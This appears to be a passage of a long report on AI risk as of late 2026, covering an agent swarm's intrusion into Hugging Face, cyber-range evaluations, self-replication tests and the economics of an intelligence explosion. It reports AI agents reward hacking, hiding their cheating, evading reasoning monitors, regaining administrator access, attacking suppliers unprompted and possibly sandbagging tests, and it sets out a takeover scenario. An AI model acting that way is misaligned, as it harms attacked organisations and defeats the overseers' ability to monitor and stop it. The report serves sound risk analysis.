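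People can worry about the incident without believing that the agents meant any harm. Hugging Face had to find and expel the intruders whatever they were looking for, and more capable agents with equally harmless motives could do much more damage. Bad scoring is also common. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, and that its training runs are too large to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commented on her article that the explanation might simply be that communication, concealment and influence over its evaluator are useful to a system that tries very hard to finish a task. That needs no ill will and would apply to almost any difficult task.

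Why the agents acted this way still matters in choosing a remedy. If bad scoring is the only cause, better tasks, better scorers and the usual safeguards should remove most of the problem. The October cases are harder to explain that way, because both agents were doing routine coding work. OpenAI suggests that they focused too much on the task and did not recognise why the safety controls mattered. It is also investigating whether advanced models come to avoid monitoring or find reasons to switch it off. In October, it had no explanation it considered satisfactory.

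## How much damage could autonomous agents do?

The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that by some time between March and September 2027, a more skilled swarm with the same faults might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this.

The world economy produces roughly $300 billion worth of goods and services a day, so an attack that cut output by a tenth would cost about $300 billion in ten days. Such an attack wouldn't require control of the entire internet. Controlling every computer online is also very unlikely, because those computers run different software behind different defences. It is more plausible that agents could seize and keep enough computers to do damage on that scale. They would have to find weaknesses, spread from one network to the next, survive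 attempts to remove them, and act together.

### Finding weaknesses

Much of the best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one set of its tests, a model has to exploit a weakness in a small target to reach hidden data. No model could solve the expert-level tasks before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

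AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

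Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, so the set could not show the limits of their abilities. The estimates understate what models can do because AISI caps the amount of text a model may process on each task. But in July AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which may make models seem more skilled than they are.

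OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a trend. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and in September it rated the model Critical.

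Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that benchmark material had got into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During this test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. On a test of browser flaws from the same June to August period, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

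The security company Irregular tested the models independently. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed against fully hardened targets, which have every protection in place. GPT-6.2 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used systems but solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical also uses the word "hardened", so the rating only makes sense if the word covers systems less protected than Irregular's hardest targets. Many of the computers in a botnet would be far easier to attack.

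### Taking over a whole network

One flaw rarely gives an attacker control of an organisation. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a long series of steps by itself.

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in results published in May; GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
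| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system; 7 steps | Mythos Preview failed in April and finished 3 of 10 in the May results |
| Zero Energy | A well-protected company network with no deliberate way in | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range had no active defenders or security software.

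Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. Its purpose was to test whether models can find and exploit a route that the designers did not plant, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The work took five months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

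The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no instructions for reaching the goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

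A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, it gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login credentials. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. The result is therefore much better evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold than of how they would get one.

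In other respects the range may have been harder to attack than real networks, as it had no neglected old systems and no staff making mistakes. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may be more secure than many working company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

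These results support one part of Amodei's claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents in the July attack, failed Zero Energy every time, while two later models solved it every time they finished. The research model that ran most of the July agents has no published score on the range, so the later models can't be fully compared with that swarm.

### Spreading and surviving removal

Building a botnet would take a very large number of break-ins. If 100,000 networks were all as easy to take over as Zero Energy, and the average run matched the median, taking over all of them would cost about $17 million in computing, and 10,000 agents could do it in six and a half days. Real networks would vary, the agents would first have to get inside each one, and defenders would react long before the end. Still, the cost of computing would not prevent such an attack, especially if a developer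 were paying for it.

The damage would depend largely on where the model ran. A frontier model needs specialised chips in a data centre, so most hijacked computers could only run commands it sent. If the model stayed on its developer's servers, the developer could end the attack by switching it off. To prevent this, the agents would have to copy the model's weights to other powerful servers and run it there.

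AISI calls this self-replication and tests the skills it requires in controlled environments. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. When AISI published the figures in December 2025, it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. Zero Energy suggests that models have since become much better at gaining access to other machines, but the test ended once they had gained access.

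The evidence is thinnest on whether agents could resist removal. In Irregular's tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The two models differed much more on finding and exploiting flaws. In real incidents, Hugging Face expelled its intruders within days, although agents inside OpenAI once regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. A persistent botnet would have to survive while software makers repaired the flaws it relied on and network operators cut off infected machines. Agents did not face that kind of pressure in AISI's ranges or in the July attack.

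### Acting together

Agents can cooperate on a large scale, as hundreds of them did against Hugging Face. But their message board depended on a single service inside OpenAI, which the company had been able to take down a few days earlier. Agents scattered across the internet would need a channel that defenders could neither find nor block.

They would also need a reason to build a botnet. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and Amodei doesn't explain why similar agents would try to take over millions of computers. They might do so because extra computers are useful for almost any difficult task. AISI's simulations give this some support, since GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in more than a quarter of runs without being asked, and such an attack can reach many victims at once. But a botnet large enough to disrupt the internet would attract attention, which agents hiding their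 cheating would try to avoid. Agents seeking a higher score would often do better with a few well-hidden machines.

### Christiano's route from hacking to takeover

Amodei's scenario is a very expensive crime, but Christiano, in his second Hinton Lecture in November, described how AI systems could overpower human institutions altogether. In his view, automated AI research could soon lead to billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He lists four advantages they would have over people: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

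| Part of the scenario | Evidence so far | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Agents have broken into real companies, and two models solve Zero Energy reliably | That they could defeat a state's defenders |
| Persuasion | AISI has run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people | That persuasion could win them political power |
| Drones and robots | OpenAI's published risk ratings cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not this | That agents could seize enough machines and use them effectively |
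| New weapons | Models help novices with difficult laboratory work | That agents could make a weapon without willing human help |
| Resisting shutdown | Models pass many self-replication tests in controlled conditions | That they could keep running while governments hunted for them |

The evidence on weapons is substantial, but it concerns people who use AI rather than agents acting on their own. In AISI's tests, non-experts with a model's help were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. Unlike those people, a swarm of agents would have to hire or deceive others to do the physical work, or take control of automated equipment. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, and some of its biology scores fell slightly from the previous model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,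 worries that models may do badly on such tests deliberately. He has no direct evidence of this, but the new model did show more signs of recognising when someone was testing it.

Christiano also argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. The July attack partly supports this, because OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the attack began. If copies were running on stolen servers in several countries, no single company could stop them all. A government might also hesitate to switch off models that hospitals, banks and its own security teams relied on.

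Since July, OpenAI has built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. This helps in the easier case, where the agents still run on the company's servers, but only if the problem is noticed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Christiano's scenario therefore requires AI that can do much more than current models. He would agree, since he expects AI research to accelerate sharply and produce the missing abilities. Someone who doubts that acceleration can accept all of AISI's results and still reject his 2027 date.

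### Defenders and the damage so far

Nobody responded to the attacks in these simulations. In the spring AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Haigh says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The median attack took 15 hours, which would give such a team time to act as long as somebody was monitoring the network overnight.

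Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws before an attacker does. In August OpenAI gave vetted security teams a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders also have a head start over criminals who rely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that the best of these trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

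That head start doesn't help against agents that escape from a developer's own tests, which is the danger Amodei describes. Those agents run on the newest models, often with the cyber safeguards switched off. Restrictions on public models can even hinder defenders, since OpenAI admits the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and the NCSC now advises organisations to do so within hours and to disconnect from the internet any old systems they cannot repair.

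Autonomous agents have done little real damage. The most prominent recent attack, on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November, took several online services down. Pensions and benefits still went out on time, and the department found no evidence that personal details had leaked, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled, but it is weak evidence for any claim about autonomous swarms. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the AI had done, and that nobody had established whether an agent ran the attack or only helped people run it.

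The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that, according to the NCSC, AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lack. This counts against the idea that catastrophic attacks are already under way. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because the strongest models are only a few months old and their public versions refuse the most dangerous requests. The NCSC's forecast is much milder than Amodei's. The agency thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

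## How AI that builds AI could accelerate progress

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design an even better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), notes that Good left implicit the repeating step, in which each new machine designs a better one.

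Good's "unquestionably" claims too much, because each machine could design a better successor while the improvements became smaller or took longer to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly object that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something other than intelligence limits the pace of research. Economists have studied the same problem for technology in general, and their models help show when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades.

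### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a given set of chips. Suppose that the number of chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Doubling A then doubles the automated workforce. Two numbers determine what happens next:

- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
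- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get. Each doubling of A divides the growth that a given effort produces by 2^β, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

Together they give

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes research about 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.4, ideas also become 1.32 times harder to find, so growth is about 15% faster and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.8, ideas become 1.74 times harder to find, so growth slows by about 13% and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. These differences compound, as the table shows for a loop whose first doubling takes a year.

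| λ = 0.6 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

AI builds its own successors without human help in all three columns, but progress accelerates only when β is 0.4.

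Even if the loop fades, it could begin with a burst of progress, because full automation would suddenly enlarge the workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands. With λ = 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress 63 times as fast, and even with β at 0.8 that speed would fall by only 13% with each doubling. The figure of 63 is unreliable, however. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are.

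In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since some limit would stop the process first. He also shows that software can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time, the time taken by one trip round the loop, shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, growth may still become faster than any steady exponential, but software stays finite at every date. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, but companies can shorten the loop by improving one model repeatedly after pretraining. A compulsory waiting period, such as the one Amodei proposes, would lengthen it.

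### How strong the returns are

Researchers often combine λ and β into one ratio, r = λ/β. The loop accelerates when r is above 1. They can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of running AI rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates (0.92/0.86) gives an r of 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

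Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, compares his figure with earlier estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Area | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
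| Efficiency of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. The others allow for both a loop that accelerates and one that fades.

The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. Tadepalli's four sources for the rate of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to more than 200%. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, more than learning everything else would.

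Chan and colleagues describe other errors that could push r either way. Most estimates cover a period when companies were also adding chips very quickly, so they may attribute to software gains that came from compute, which would make r too high. But most of them ignore improvements after pretraining, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill estimate the number of researchers by counting people who published papers, and the count depends on which neighbouring fields they include.

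If the higher estimates are right, progress could accelerate very quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If doublings take 4.5 months at the start, software would be improving ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

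But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress, contrary to the usual assumption. The speed of an explosion depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio. With the same ratio, lowering λ to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.6 stretches them to about 37. Two people who agree on r could therefore disagree by a factor of two about how long governments would have to respond.

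### When AI does only part of the work

So far the model has assumed that AI does everything. Suppose instead that AI speeds up a share f of the work s times and people do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − f years for the human part and f/s years for AI's part. Overall, the work goes

1/(1 − f + f/s)

times as fast.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI's part 10 times as fast | AI's part instant |
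|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Making AI faster soon stops helping, because the human part takes up most of the time. If AI does its part instantly, automating 95% of the work instead of 80% makes research four times as fast, and going from 95% to 99% makes it five times as fast again. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, which may well be the hardest, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing.

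The formula assumes that nobody can make up for scarce human work by doing more cheap automated work. Sometimes they can, for example by running a hundred quick tests in place of an expert's judgement. Tadepalli's central assumption allows some of this substitution. With 80% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research in his model can go up to 62 times as fast, instead of five. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how easily researchers can replace one kind of work with another, which nobody has measured well.

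The share of tasks that AI automates also grows as AI improves. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires AI both to gain new tasks quickly and to become cheaper to run quickly. If AI only gains tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and if it only gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks limit progress. He estimates the return on gaining tasks at 3.45, well above the required 1, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 simulations he ran to account for uncertainty. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the published evidence he chose to cover.

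The estimate for gaining tasks relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do a research task if it can do other tasks that take people just as long. That may be true of writing code, but it's doubtful for choosing a research direction, which an expert may do in an hour after years of experience.

In his model, efficiency gains are the tighter limit in 80% of the runs, so holding them down would be the way to prevent an explosion. Cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate of 1.07, but it would take a 60% cut at the top of his range.

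Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way the loop could stall. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still use half as much compute as before, and the gains would stop. They call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new kinds of model.

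For the same reason, AI progress might speed up only in the narrow skills that improve AI, such as coding and mathematics, while AI's usefulness in messier work grows at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they note that a system improving only its benchmark scores might discover better ways to learn, which would help with everything else.

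### Scarce chips for experiments

AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as people to plan them. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year. A million automated researchers would choose those experiments better than a thousand people could, but they still couldn't run more than 100. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, then by the partial-automation formula even infinitely fast researchers would only double the speed.

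Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys far more chips per researcher when chip prices fall, that suggests chips and researchers can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two can largely replace each other, and near 0, adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

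The answer depended on how they counted compute. When they used total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, and a software explosion looked possible. When they used the number of experiments the companies could run at close to the size of the latest models, it was about 0. In that case the loop would accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, which they consider implausible.

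The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many inputs are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. If that ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Researchers would have to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. But this gain happens only once, so to keep the loop going, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

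Some improvements also help only at large scale. The Transformer design, for example, helps far more in big training runs than in small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore discover excellent algorithms but lack the compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies were scaling up, and would look for other kinds if compute were fixed.

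Data could be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. In coding and mathematics, models can generate their own practice problems and check the answers. AI research partly works this way, because an agent can change a program and measure the result. But biology often needs slow, expensive laboratory work.

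If AI earns enough money, companies can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for further research, alongside a technological one, in which better technology speeds up further research. Together, the two loops could produce explosive growth even where better software alone wouldn't. But the economic loop is slower, since factories and data centres take years to build.

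### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Both research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have recently tripled each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency.
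2. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's index score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, which by the authors' approximation takes about 15% more effort per point.

They then estimated how much AI has contributed. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, even if AI had given no help at the start. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but that it is strengthening and could become so in the near future.

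This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The 9% is an average, so if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, AI's contribution over those points would have reached the threshold. The threshold also depends on the result of the first step. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all of training. If that were right and effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below what AI already contributes. The lowest estimate they cite, 1.5-fold a year, would raise it above 40%.

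In a July note from METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They thought the most uncertain link in the loop was how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reach a similar conclusion. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and they treat a later intelligence explosion as a separate possibility. They believe that AI's contribution is still below the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

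Forecasts about automation are also easy to confuse with forecasts about acceleration, but an AI system could build its own successor without progress becoming three times as fast. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%.

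The survey came before the faster progress of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that. Anthropic could still buy more chips and hire more people during that time, so its faster progress doesn't show that the loop would keep accelerating without them.

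## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until the autumn of 2026, most of what outsiders knew about AI's contribution to AI research came from the companies doing the research. Anthropic then let METR staff examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup was due to AI. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer is right.

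### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's work required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and data on the chips used in each kind of training, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and ruled some topics out of the interviews.

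METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. METR admits that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should on a question this important. The public evidence is therefore mainly a trend in test scores, and outsiders can't check the evidence that convinced METR.

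METR's judgement is somewhat more credible because METR says it would find a clear acceleration surprising. It explains that some other input would have to grow remarkably to make up for diminishing returns and the need for more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Most of the METR staff on the project still came to believe in the doubling, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that some disagreement remained within the team.

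### From test scores to "twice as fast"

The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. An index of this kind estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Equal steps on the scale are meant to represent equal multiples of ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

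METR measured the rate of progress as the slope of a line through the scores of successive models. It found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic's models gained as much in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
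|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| The same, under other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure in the document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

At the bottom of the range, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration. The ratio depends partly on the date at which the faster line begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from the spring, compared two dates for Anthropic's models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the ratio was 4.28, because the new line then depended almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview.

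METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz, who accepts the doubling, concedes that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, so the best evidence that progress is still accelerating comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

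METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing their scores would understate its progress. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make 1.9 an overestimate of real improvement. On the other hand, some growth rates rose again recently, and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects.

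### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. It based the estimate partly on ruling out the most obvious alternative, since it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly works as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

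Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano read the acceleration differently. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI. Part of this disagreement may come from how spending on agents is counted. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, or roughly $600,000 over a working year. An economist can count that money as extra input, while METR would count the work it buys as AI's contribution. The two accounts conflict only over the rest of the spending, and Anthropic has not published enough to separate the two.

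### Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

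Even so, the answers need not contradict a doubling overall. The partial-automation formula from the previous section gives the overall speed when AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast. Setting s to 12 and the overall speed to 2,

1/(1 − f + f/12) = 2, so f = 0.5 ÷ (11/12) ≈ 55%

AI would be speeding up about 55% of the work twelvefold, while people did the other 45% at their old pace. The share changes with the overall figure:

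| Overall speed | Share of the work that AI does 12 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 25% |
| 2 times | 55% |
| 3 times | 73% |

If this picture is right, staff who feel twice as productive as they did in the summer have sped up the company very little. If AI speeds up 55% of the work, doing that share 12 times as fast instead of 6 raises the company's overall speed only from 1.83 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Even instant AI would raise it to just 2.2 times.

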